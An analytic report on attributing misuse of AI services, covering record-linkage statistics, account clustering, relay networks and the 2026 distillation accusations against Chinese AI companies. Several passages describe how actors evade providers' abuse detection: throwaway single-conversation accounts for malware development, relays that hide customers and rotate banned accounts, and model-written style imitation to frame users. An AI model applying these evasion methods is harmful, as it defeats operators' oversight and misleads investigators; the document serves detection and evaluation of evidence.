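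The results probably differ because the studies used different tests. Alperin and colleagues attacked a single program and tested imitation only on fan fiction by five prolific authors. An operator that compares several measures of style should be harder to fool than one that relies on a single program. But the two reassuring studies tested models that were out of date by late 2026, and asked them to imitate people from a few samples or short extracts.

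Newer models may not need writing samples to imitate someone's style if the target is well known. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They then asked it who had written them. It named the target as the author of at least one imitation for 45 percent of the 166 users whom it knew well and had recognised from real comments. Because the same model wrote and judged the comments, a different attribution method might have made this mistake less often.

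An attacker who wants to frame an ordinary user by imitating their writing normally needs samples of that person's prompts, which are rarely public. But someone who steals a chat account may also get its saved conversations. So if requests from a stolen account sound like its owner, that is weak evidence that the owner wrote them.

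## How are weak signals combined to group accounts?

A similar writing style, a common software library or a shared network region is weak evidence that two accounts have the same actor. Several such signals together may be strong evidence, but an operator needs a way to combine them. Statisticians developed one for record linkage, the problem of finding records in two files that describe the same person when no ID number connects them.

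### Adding up the evidence

The standard method comes from Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). It compares two records one characteristic at a time. For each result, m is the probability of seeing it if the records belong to the same person, and u is the probability if they belong to different people. The likelihood ratio is m divided by u. Suppose 60 percent of account pairs with the same actor share an odd folder name, but only one unrelated pair in 10,000 does. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.0001, so a match is 6,000 times as probable if the accounts belong to the same actor.

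If the signals are independent, an analyst can multiply their ratios or, equivalently, add the logarithms of the ratios. Base-2 logarithms give the total in bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the accounts belong together. The fingerprint bits calculated earlier are the special case where m is 1, because they assume that the same device always shows the same trait. The table below uses invented data to compare two accounts in the ferry case.

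| Result of the comparison | m | u | Ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same odd folder name | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 6,000 | 12.6 |
| Same client library | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 3 |
| Same network region | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 8 | 3 |
| Different active hours | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | −2 |
| No payment card on one account | | | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 96,000 | 16.6 |

A difference counts against a link, and missing information counts for nothing. As with browser fingerprints, rare matches count for more than common ones.

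A difference between two accounts is weaker evidence that they belong to different actors if one actor could easily have caused it. Suppose two accounts run by the same actor have different phone numbers 90 percent of the time, and two accounts run by unrelated actors almost always do. The likelihood ratio for different numbers is then about 0.9, or −0.15 bits, which barely counts against grouping the accounts. A matching number would still be strong evidence for grouping them.

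An operator can estimate u by comparing random pairs of accounts, since the two accounts in nearly every pair belong to different people. Estimating m is harder because it requires accounts known to belong to the same actor. Most of those come from actors the operator has already caught, who may be more careless than the rest. Fellegi and Sunter also show how to estimate both probabilities from the records being compared, but warn that these estimates rely heavily on the signals being independent.

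The method then compares each pair's likelihood ratio with two thresholds. It classifies pairs above the upper threshold as links and pairs below the lower one as non-links, and a person has to check the "possible links" in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen rates of false and missed links, this rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided.

### Signals counted twice

Adding the bits from each signal is correct only if the signals are independent once we know whether the accounts share an actor. For example, among accounts run by different actors, a chance match on one signal must not make a chance match on another more likely.

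An IP address and the country derived from it fail this test. Suppose a matching address is worth 12 bits and a matching country is worth 5. Two accounts with the same address always have the same country, whoever owns them, so the country adds nothing once the address matches. The correct total is 12 bits, and an operator who adds the two to get 17 overstates the odds by a factor of 32. The country is still useful for comparing accounts whose addresses differ.

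*Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale*, the project page of the free linkage program Splink, gives a similar example, in which a city field is almost perfectly correlated with the postcode. The usual remedy is to merge the overlapping fields or drop one. In *FlexRL*, Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026) merged working status and branch of industry in an Italian household survey into a single occupation field. Their software then warned them that occupation was also associated with sex.

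Signals in attack logs can overlap in ways that are hard to spot. Two accounts may share folder names, an instruction file and an order of tool calls because both users downloaded the same toolkit. An operator who treats these matches as independent and counts each as 6 bits of evidence gets a total of 18 bits. But if every copy of the toolkit produces all three traits, and both accounts have the toolkit in one of every 64 unrelated pairs, the three matches together are worth only 6 bits.

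Researchers disagree about how much harm such overlaps do. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would be "quite robust" to them if the files contained enough identifying information. Khvatov and Neyman (2026), in *CVPL*, found severe errors when they used the standard method to match simulated records with versions altered for privacy. The method linked 93 percent of the records, but only 13 percent of the links were correct. This was a harsh test, because privacy tools change individual values while preserving the correlations between them. Still, an attacker's account usually contains much less identifying information than a census form, so Fellegi and Sunter's view may not apply to it.

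### Why most links can be false

The operator also has to consider how likely a link between two accounts was before it looked at the evidence. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* includes this by adding the logarithm of the starting odds to the total. These odds are usually very low because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts.

Suppose one actor has 200 of a service's 100,000 accounts, and each of the others belongs to a different person. There are 100,000 × 99,999 / 2 pairs of accounts, or about 5 billion. The actor owns both accounts in 200 × 199 / 2 of these pairs, or 19,900. The odds that a random pair has the same owner are therefore about 1 to 251,000.

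To be 95 percent confident in a link, the operator needs final odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence must supply a likelihood ratio of 19 × 251,000, or about 4.8 million (roughly 22 bits). The two ferry accounts in the table had 16.6 bits of evidence. On this service, they would have only about a 28 percent probability of belonging together.

Suppose the operator has a program that finds 90 percent of the true pairs and wrongly links only one unrelated pair in 100,000. It finds 17,910 true links but also produces about 50,000 false ones, so only 26 percent of its links are right. For 95 percent to be right, it could wrongly link no more than one unrelated pair in about 5.3 million. If the service had a million accounts, and still only 200 belonged to the actor, the operator would need almost 7 more bits of evidence.

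Robach and colleagues show how much results vary between real programs. They tried to match people across the 2012 and 2014 rounds of the Italian survey, using five fields such as birth year and occupation. In Emilia-Romagna, 898 of the roughly 2.25 million possible pairs were true matches. The table gives results for four programs on their default settings, including the researchers' own FlexRL.

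| Program | True links | False links | Share of true pairs found | Share of links that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reclin2 | 721 | 339,232 | 80% | 0.2% |
| fastLink | 467 | 850 | 52% | 35% |
| FlexRL | 297 | 103 | 33% | 74% |
| diyar | 20 | 0 | 2% | 100% |

The program that found the most people was useless as evidence about any particular pair. Only one program made no mistakes, and it missed almost everyone. These people also had no reason to hide from the survey.

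### How false links chain together

The simplest way to turn linked pairs into clusters is to group all accounts connected by a chain of links. If account A is linked to B, and B to C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C have nothing in common. Computer scientists call these groups connected components. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, traces their use for this purpose to the 1990s and notes that they are efficient to compute.

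The drawback is that every pair of accounts in a component becomes an implied match, as *TransClean* (2025) points out. If four accounts form a chain, A–B–C–D, the three links imply six matches. If the link between B and C is false, four of those six are wrong.

In the example, each of the 50,000 false links joins two of the 100,000 accounts, so an account has one false link on average. The actor's 200 accounts therefore have about 200 false links to strangers. Following those links would add about 200 innocent accounts to the group, as many as the actor controls, and then every account linked to those.

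An average of one random link per account is also the threshold above which a "giant component" forms, a single cluster that contains a substantial share of all the accounts. Below that average, random links produce only small clusters. An account stays outside the giant component only if none of its links leads into it, so when the average is 2 links, the component's share of the accounts, S, satisfies S = 1 − e^(−2S), which gives about 0.8. If the program wrongly linked two in every 100,000 unrelated pairs instead of one, about 80,000 of the 100,000 accounts would end up in one cluster.

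Following every link can chain unrelated records together through common values. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) reports tests of this using F1, a score that combines the share of true pairs found with the share of links that are correct, where 1 is perfect. Following every link reduced F1 from 0.540 to 0.000 on one dataset and from 0.667 to 0.002 on another. On a small, clean set of restaurant records, it did no harm, and F1 was 1.

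The giant-component calculation assumes that false links fall on pairs of accounts randomly and independently. In practice, they tend to cluster because strangers share toolkits, phone carriers and offices. If 317 unrelated people used the same prompt template and the program linked every pair of them, those links would account for all 50,000 false links. The operator would then find a dense cluster of 317 accounts instead of a giant component, and that cluster would look even more convincing than the real actor's 200 accounts.

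### Limiting false merges

Fellegi and Sunter recognized that comparing every pair was impractical, so they proposed blocking, which means sorting records into groups, for example by the sound of the surname, and comparing only records in the same group. Splitting the 100,000 accounts into 100 equal blocks would cut the number of comparisons by a factor of about 100. If the error rate stayed the same, only about 500 false links would remain. But the error rate would probably rise, because accounts in the same block are alike in some way.

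Blocking also hides true links. If the actor's accounts were split evenly between two blocks, the operator would compare only 9,900 of the 19,900 true pairs and end up with two clusters. The operator can block more than once, for example first by network and then by prompt template, and combine the links from each pass. However, *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) cites an older warning from record linkage that a false match in one pass can spread into the others.

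Another remedy is to require more than one link before an account can join a cluster. In the example, each of the actor's accounts has true links to about 179 of the others. About 200 strangers have a false link to one of the actor's accounts, but if false links are random, the expected number of strangers with two is 0.2. Requiring two links would therefore keep out nearly all the strangers while still admitting nearly all of the actor's accounts. It would not help with the 317 people with the same template, because they are all linked to one another.

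Density-based clustering is a more flexible version of this idea. It forms clusters where many accounts are close together and leaves isolated accounts ungrouped. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* uses such a method so that one-off attacks and ordinary sessions don't have to be assigned to a campaign. Correlation clustering, which the 2020 review also describes, uses evidence against links as well as evidence for them. It looks for the grouping with the most links inside clusters and the most non-links between them.

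Looking at the links around a given link can also recover true matches. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) compared connected components with a method that may keep a link of middling strength if it lies inside a dense group. The second method found many more true matches on every dataset, including records of HIV patients. The share of links that were correct rose only slightly, because the strict threshold used for connected components had already removed most false links.

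*Entity Resolution in Practice* recommends checking each merge directly. In its example, a record with few details matches one business in Portland and another in Seattle. Following those matches would merge the two businesses without comparing them, but a direct comparison would block the merge.

An analyst can make the same check by hand, but not for every pair. At two minutes each, the roughly 68,000 links in the example would take over 2,200 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Fellegi and Sunter thought linkage was of "doubtful utility" if many pairs needed manual review. It makes more sense for analysts to review whole clusters, starting with any single link that holds two large groups together. If that link is false, removing it corrects thousands of implied matches.

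### Accounts that act in step

Timing can provide stronger evidence when an actor makes many accounts do the same thing. In the early 2010s, Facebook began using a system called SynchroTrap to group accounts by timing. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) explains that attackers often run their accounts from a few machines and have to meet customers' deadlines, so the accounts tend to repeatedly act at about the same time.

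SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and an object, such as the page the account liked or the IP address it used. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object within a set period, such as an hour. The system measures the accounts' similarity by dividing the number of matched actions by the total number of distinct actions, counting each match once. If one account performs ten actions, another performs eight, and six match, their similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5. SynchroTrap links pairs of accounts whose similarity over a longer period, such as a week, is above a threshold, and each connected component of linked accounts becomes a group. It compares only actions that involve the same object, which is a form of blocking.

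In August 2013 the system found more than 2 million accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that over 99 percent of the accounts were malicious. In the three areas where Facebook already had detectors, those detectors had missed at least three-quarters of the accounts.

SynchroTrap achieved this accuracy partly by discarding every cluster with fewer than 200 accounts, so the result is little evidence of how well it detects small groups. It would have discarded the twelve accounts in the ferry case. Of the accounts it found promoting rogue apps, attackers had taken over about 64 percent with malware or by tricking their owners. Cao and colleagues therefore cancelled only the actions that matched those of other accounts in the cluster, which helped to spare the owners' own activity.

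Newer methods compare several kinds of action. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) also links accounts that do similar things within the same period, but warns that actors can dilute the signal with irrelevant actions. Busy accounts can also overlap by chance, a problem Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) address in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. They shuffle the links between accounts and the items they share, while keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity roughly the same. They then check how often a random pair of equally busy accounts would be as similar as the real pair.

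Correcting for account activity can reverse a conclusion. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce that similarity less than 1 percent of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90 percent of the time for the more active pair. Operators of AI services face the same problem with software companies that send thousands of similar requests a day.

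Silva and colleagues combine the results for reposts, hashtags and web links by multiplying their probabilities. They acknowledge that the three signals are not independent, so the product can rank accounts by suspicion but is not the true probability of a coincidence. On nine influence operations from Twitter, their best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC ranged from nearly perfect for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34, worse than guessing, for an Iranian one. The method ignores timing, and similar behaviour may reflect shared interests rather than coordination.

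*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) likewise finds that coordinated accounts can look normal individually but very similar as a group. It adds that these accounts are harder to detect when a campaign employs real people.

All these methods need a fair amount of activity from each account. Silva and colleagues could score only accounts that had at least ten posts of a relevant kind and met other conditions. Only about half of the accounts in the nine operations qualified, and in one Iranian operation, 227 out of 2,519 did.

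### One conversation per account

An actor who uses each account only briefly leaves much less to compare. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who used ChatGPT to develop Windows malware, which was hidden in a copy of a popular gaming tool. The actor signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another.

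OpenAI found the accounts through its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" and banned them. It doesn't say how many there were or how it linked them, so we can't judge from this case how well any particular method works. But a simple calculation shows why such accounts are hard to group.

Suppose the actor had 40 of the service's 100,000 accounts. Only 780 pairs of accounts would then share that actor, so the starting odds for any pair would be about 1 to 6.4 million, and 95 percent confidence would take 27 bits of evidence instead of 22. Each account's conversations might show that the user wrote in Russian (5 bits), had a throwaway email address (4 bits) and was writing Windows malware (7 bits). Even if these signals were independent, two accounts that matched on all three would have only about a 1 percent chance of sharing an actor. The operator would therefore not group the accounts,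 and would treat one persistent malware developer as 40 minor users.

The odds improve if the operator compares only accounts that its filters have flagged for malware. With 300 such accounts, including all 40 of the actor's, the starting odds that both accounts in a pair belong to the actor are about 1 to 57. All 300 accounts share the malware signal, so it no longer helps to tell them apart, but the other 9 bits raise the chance for a matching pair to about 90 percent. That estimate is still optimistic, because Russian and throwaway addresses may be more common among malware developers than among other users. The filters may also miss some of the actor's conversations, such as one asking for help with a faulty web request, which an honest programmer might also need.

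The code may provide a better link. To improve a program one step at a time, the actor probably had to paste existing code into each new conversation. If a passage that the model wrote for one account later appears in another account's prompt, the two accounts are very likely connected, unless the passage also appears in a public project. The operator can find such a match only if it has kept the text or some measurements of it.

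Links of this kind would form a chain, because each version of the code resembles the previous one much more than it resembles the first. Grouping by connected components would keep the whole chain together. The two-link rule that kept unrelated accounts out of the 200-account cluster would break it up, because each new account might be linked only to the one before. An operator could let one very strong link, such as a long shared passage of unpublished code, join two accounts, while still requiring several links when the signals are weaker.

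## Who is behind requests sent through resellers and relays?

Grouping accounts by actor works best when each account has one actor behind it. Many accounts belong to relays, which are third-party services that pass other people's requests to an AI provider through accounts they control. One relay account can carry requests from a dozen strangers, and a single customer's requests can be spread across thousands of accounts. A provider that treats each account as a person can therefore mistake several people for one actor and also count one person as several actors in the same logs.

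### How a relay works

A relay gives each customer a web address and a key that works only with the relay. The customer's software sends its requests to that address instead of the AI provider's. The relay checks the customer's balance, chooses one of its own accounts with the provider, replaces the customer's key with that account's key, and forwards the request. The response returns through the relay, which can save a copy. If the provider bans the account, the relay switches to another, and the customer may not notice.

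When a request comes through a relay, the provider's log contains the relay's account and the address of the relay's server, or of a proxy in front of it. The prompt is often the only part of the record that comes from the relay's customer.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes "transfer stations", businesses that buy API access in other countries and resell it to startups and other professional users in China. A request sent through one of them may just be from a programmer who wants help with a faulty app.

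Relays also look like some legitimate services. A single setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, determines where it sends requests. Schmalbach points out in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* that the same setting can direct them to a company's own gateway, a service that routes requests between models, or an unofficial reseller.

Anthropic tried to learn who was behind relayed requests by hiding a marker in Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, versions from April 2, 2026 onwards checked for a Chinese time zone, a Chinese relay address or a connection to a Chinese AI laboratory. The program recorded the result in tiny changes to text that it sent with each prompt, so the marker passed through the relay. According to it-daily, an Anthropic developer called it an experiment to stop unauthorised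 resellers and distillation. Anthropic began removing the marker after users protested.

Such a marker can show that a relay's customer is probably in China. Even a connection to a laboratory's own address would not show that the laboratory was collecting training data, since its engineers might be using Claude for ordinary programming.

### Four roles in one request

An ordinary customer, such as the veterinary clinic, owns the credential, manages the account, writes the prompts and keeps the output. A relay can divide these roles among several parties. Suppose a student in Manila verifies an account for a small fee, and a relay runs it. A delivery company in Chengdu pays the relay and writes the prompts. The relay saves the exchanges and sells copies to an AI laboratory.

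| Role | Who fills it here | Evidence in the provider's log |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the credential | The student | Name and identity document |
| Manager of the account | The relay | Source address, payments and timing |
| Author of the prompt | The delivery company | Text of the prompt |
| Party that keeps the output | The delivery company, the relay and the laboratory | Usually none |

An investigator could correctly identify the student, the relay and the delivery company without learning of the laboratory. If the key was stolen, its owner would be another victim.

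Anthropic found an account used to produce a state-associated laboratory's grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. But the account relayed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had produced the whole application in about an hour. An operator that treated the account as one actor would have attributed the other customers' work to that laboratory.

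The log may also be missing part of a relay customer's activity. The platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude sent some of their biology questions to other companies' models, so no single company could see everything a given researcher had asked.

### The accusations of February 2026

The four roles matter most in distillation, where the party that wants the output may not appear in the account records. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting Claude's capabilities to improve their own models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (the maker of the Kimi models), and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

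The accounts came from relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, so using the network was not enough to implicate a customer in distillation.

In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic reported identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. This is good evidence that one party managed the accounts but, as with accounts from a farm, weaker evidence of who wrote the prompts. A relay that divides its customers' requests evenly among its accounts will make the accounts look coordinated regardless of who the customers are.

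Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek using request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt. The Moonshot campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used hundreds of accounts of various types, but the metadata matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff.

This could be strong evidence, depending on what matched. A researcher's work email address in hundreds of requests would be hard to explain as coincidence, but a common surname in a folder path would prove much less. Anthropic doesn't say which fields it used or how many requests contained them.

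Anthropic attributed a campaign to MiniMax, citing metadata and traces of the company's infrastructure, and checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. Anthropic was already watching the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was meant to improve. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

A match with a laboratory's roadmap is weak evidence by itself. In an invented example, ten laboratories are equally likely to be responsible, and the campaign's timing would certainly fit the guilty laboratory's roadmap but would also fit any innocent one's 30 percent of the time. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, which raises the probability that the matching laboratory is responsible from 10 percent to about 27 percent. The quick move to the new model adds little, because any laboratory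 collecting Claude's output would want the newest version. The case against MiniMax therefore depends mainly on the metadata and infrastructure evidence, which Anthropic has not published.

### Two different totals for Alibaba

In a June 2026 letter to US senators and White House officials, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of running the largest known distillation campaign against Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* puts the campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5.

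In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges that took place between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day.

The two totals cover periods that overlap from May 1 to June 5, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June total of 28.8 million exchanges averages about 640,000 a day over 45 days. At least 122 million of September's 151 million exchanges were not in the June total. If the June count was complete, those 122 million fell in the 56 days from June 6 to July 31, an average of about 2.2 million a day. That is below the reported peak, so both totals could be right if the campaign more than tripled its daily rate.

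The scope may have changed as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* says the letter described a campaign aimed at software engineering and agentic reasoning. The September report also covers the extraction of Claude's reasoning and Alibaba's use of Claude to develop its own training systems. Anthropic may therefore have attributed some of the earlier traffic to Alibaba only after the letter. The September report doesn't reconcile the figures, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from new activity and how much from a wider count.

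### Accounts shared by rival companies

Anthropic says that Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, an electronics company that makes the MiMo models. Anthropic says this is because different organisations often use the same relay networks.

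This means that two requests on one account might come from competitors, so a shared account is not the strong evidence of a shared actor that it would normally be. Totals also depend on how the operator attributes requests. If Alibaba wrote 70 percent of the requests in a pool, and DeepSeek and other customers wrote the rest, an operator that attributed the whole pool to Alibaba would overstate Alibaba's traffic by more than 40 percent. Anthropic does not say whether it attributed the 151 million exchanges one request at a time.

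An operator can try to separate a relay's customers by what stays constant in each customer's requests. For example, Anthropic reports that Alibaba's software added the same text to each request, which could identify the same pipeline on accounts with many users. If the same stream of requests stops on one relay and resumes on another, the two relays probably had a customer in common. This evidence is weaker if one business runs both relays, because that business might have moved all its customers at once.

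An operator can also become a customer of a suspected relay, send a prompt containing a random string through it, and search its own logs for that string to see which account delivered the prompt. Repeating this would reveal more of the relay's accounts, but not who its other customers are.

### People who did not know they were using Claude

The September report also accuses companies of sending Claude their own customers' prompts. Anthropic says that over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Kimi. Moonshot passed Claude's answers back to them and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

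That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which would not look unusual for any single user. At Alibaba's peak, the average was roughly 850.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did something similar but was more selective. It looked for customers using its models through outside coding tools, such as Claude Code, and forwarded some of their requests.

Many of these customers described their work in detail. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person from a camera system in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded requests from an IT worker who was handling data from a Russian agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. The requests included working credentials for a government database.

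Users of an AI service who name their institution usually help the operator identify them. Here, the prompts correctly described the people who wrote them, but Moonshot and DeepSeek had decided to send those prompts to Anthropic. An analyst who didn't know about the forwarding could have reported that the Chinese military and a Russian defence agency had obtained covert access to Claude, though they may never have wanted it.

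Writing style would be misleading too. Anthropic says that Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude to make training data. The traffic contained personal details of hundreds of people in at least a dozen languages. Stylometry might correctly divide it among hundreds of writers without identifying the company that sent it.

Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi gave Claude's answers to its customers. An operator could check its own logs for this. If a customer saw Claude's answer and replied to it, the next request should include that answer among the earlier turns. In a replay of an old conversation, Xiaomi's model would have written the earlier answers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used this test.

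Anthropic also suggests that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of one of its models to collect conversations for this purpose, because most of the traffic began just as the trial was ending. But companies often offer free trials to attract customers, so the timing is weak evidence of that motive.

The report gives totals for five companies, over periods of very different lengths. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

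| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The averages may be misleading, because Anthropic could have chosen a particularly busy two weeks.

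### Buyers and hidden owners

A company can also acquire Claude's output without sending the requests itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from applications and routing services that had logged their users' exchanges with Claude. No record of those exchanges would contain SenseTime's name, because the sale happened afterwards. However, SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software, and Anthropic may have learned of the purchases from those conversations.

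Anthropic says that MiniMax, the last company in the report, ran a relay through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none from China. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax set it up to harvest exchanges for training. A simpler, commercial explanation is that customers in China can get Chinese models directly and need a relay only for foreign ones. The shell company's ownership is more important evidence, but Anthropic doesn't say how it established who owns it.

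### From a shared relay to a named company

To get from a relay's accounts to a company, an investigator has to establish several things, and outsiders can check very few of them.

| Claim | What Anthropic has made public | What only Anthropic can check |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts belong together | Descriptions of shared payments, timing and proxies | Payment, login and address records |
| One customer sent a given set of requests | Descriptions of repeated patterns | Prompts, responses and metadata |
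| The customer was a particular company | For two companies, a statement that metadata matched staff | The matching fields and how often they appeared |
| The company trained a model on the output | Descriptions of training work that the company did with Claude | The conversations about that work |

The public evidence supports the claim that relays gave Chinese users access to Claude on a huge scale. It is also good evidence of systematic extraction, because few ordinary businesses would send millions of requests designed to produce training data. But the link to each named company rests on Anthropic's statements alone. Anthropic published internet addresses and domains for the network of fake dating apps, but its report includes none for the distillation campaigns. Publishing them might have helped the relays avoid detection, but it would also have let outsiders test part of the case.

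Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, and it can compare millions of requests that nobody else has seen, but its evidence still has to rule out other explanations. A data vendor could have run the Alibaba campaign and sold the results, since SenseTime's purchases show that such vendors exist. Anthropic also found requests for help with Alibaba's internal training systems, which a vendor would be less likely to need. But rivals shared some of these accounts, so Anthropic would need to show that the customer who asked for this help also ran the campaign.

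Employees could also have used relays without instructions from their employer. Alibaba banned its workers from using Claude Code in July (Hale, 2026, *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*), which suggests that at least some had been using it. An Alibaba employee's name in the metadata would therefore be weak evidence of a company campaign if it appeared only in ordinary programming requests, but much stronger evidence if that person's requests were part of a pipeline producing data for Qwen.

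It is even harder to tell from logs whether a company trained on the output, because the logs end when the response leaves the operator and only the company has its training records. Anthropic can see more when the company's engineers ask Claude for help with their training software, as it says engineers at Alibaba, Zhipu and SenseTime did.

### What others have corroborated

In February, Anthropic said that industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own services "in some cases". It didn't name the partners or say which cases. A match could be useful because another company's logs might show what a relay customer did outside Claude. It would be less useful if both companies had only noticed the same relay, which might have thousands of customers.

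OpenAI made a separate accusation that month, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and harvested its models' output, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. This supports the view that DeepSeek engages in distillation, but because it concerns OpenAI's models, it can't show that a particular set of Claude accounts belonged to DeepSeek. Google also reported an extraction case involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. That is independent evidence that Claude is not the only target, but it doesn't help identify Anthropic's attackers.

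Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that an April White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory on distillation. Five of them (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai) also appear in Anthropic's September report, but Anthropic doesn't accuse the sixth, StepFun.

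Intelligence agencies may have sources that no AI company has, so their agreement could be important, but it would count for less if they relied on Anthropic's findings. *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly backed the investigation. Treating the advisory as fully independent could therefore mean counting the same logs twice.

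The advisory's passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models that each company allegedly copied, but don't explain how the agencies traced the activity to the two companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are listed as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out in the second half of 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. The list could make sense only if the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

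The advisory and Anthropic's report are also hard to reconcile on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and it describes an attempt on Fable only in Zhipu's case. It says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests to Claude Opus. The agencies may have other evidence, but Anthropic's report does not support their claim about Fable.

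### The denials

The Chinese government first responded directly in July, after US officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation. The commerce ministry said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal basis, in a statement translated in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry also called the accusations a double standard, saying it understood that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET notes that the ministry rejected the accusation while also arguing that distillation is common in both countries.

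Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers, like the ministry, pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations. The ministry also said that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain their success. That is a reasonable objection to the claim that K3 depended on a particular new model, since Moonshot would have had little time to collect the data and train on it. It is weaker against claims about campaigns that ran for months against older models.

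US companies disagreed about distillation too. Caixin Global reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urged policymakers in a joint letter in July not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised extraction. The letter was about which rules to adopt, so it doesn't settle whether the accused companies used fraudulent accounts.

*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that in September the commerce ministry called the US agencies' accusations groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the AI industry. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the claim that it had forwarded customers' requests, and DeepSeek did not reply to a question sent outside office hours. Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, The Next Web reports. A company facing possible sanctions has good reasons not to discuss the case, so its silence is poor evidence of guilt.

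China's state-run *Global Times* carried a rebuttal of the June letter. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng said the accusations were meant to hold back China's AI industry. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

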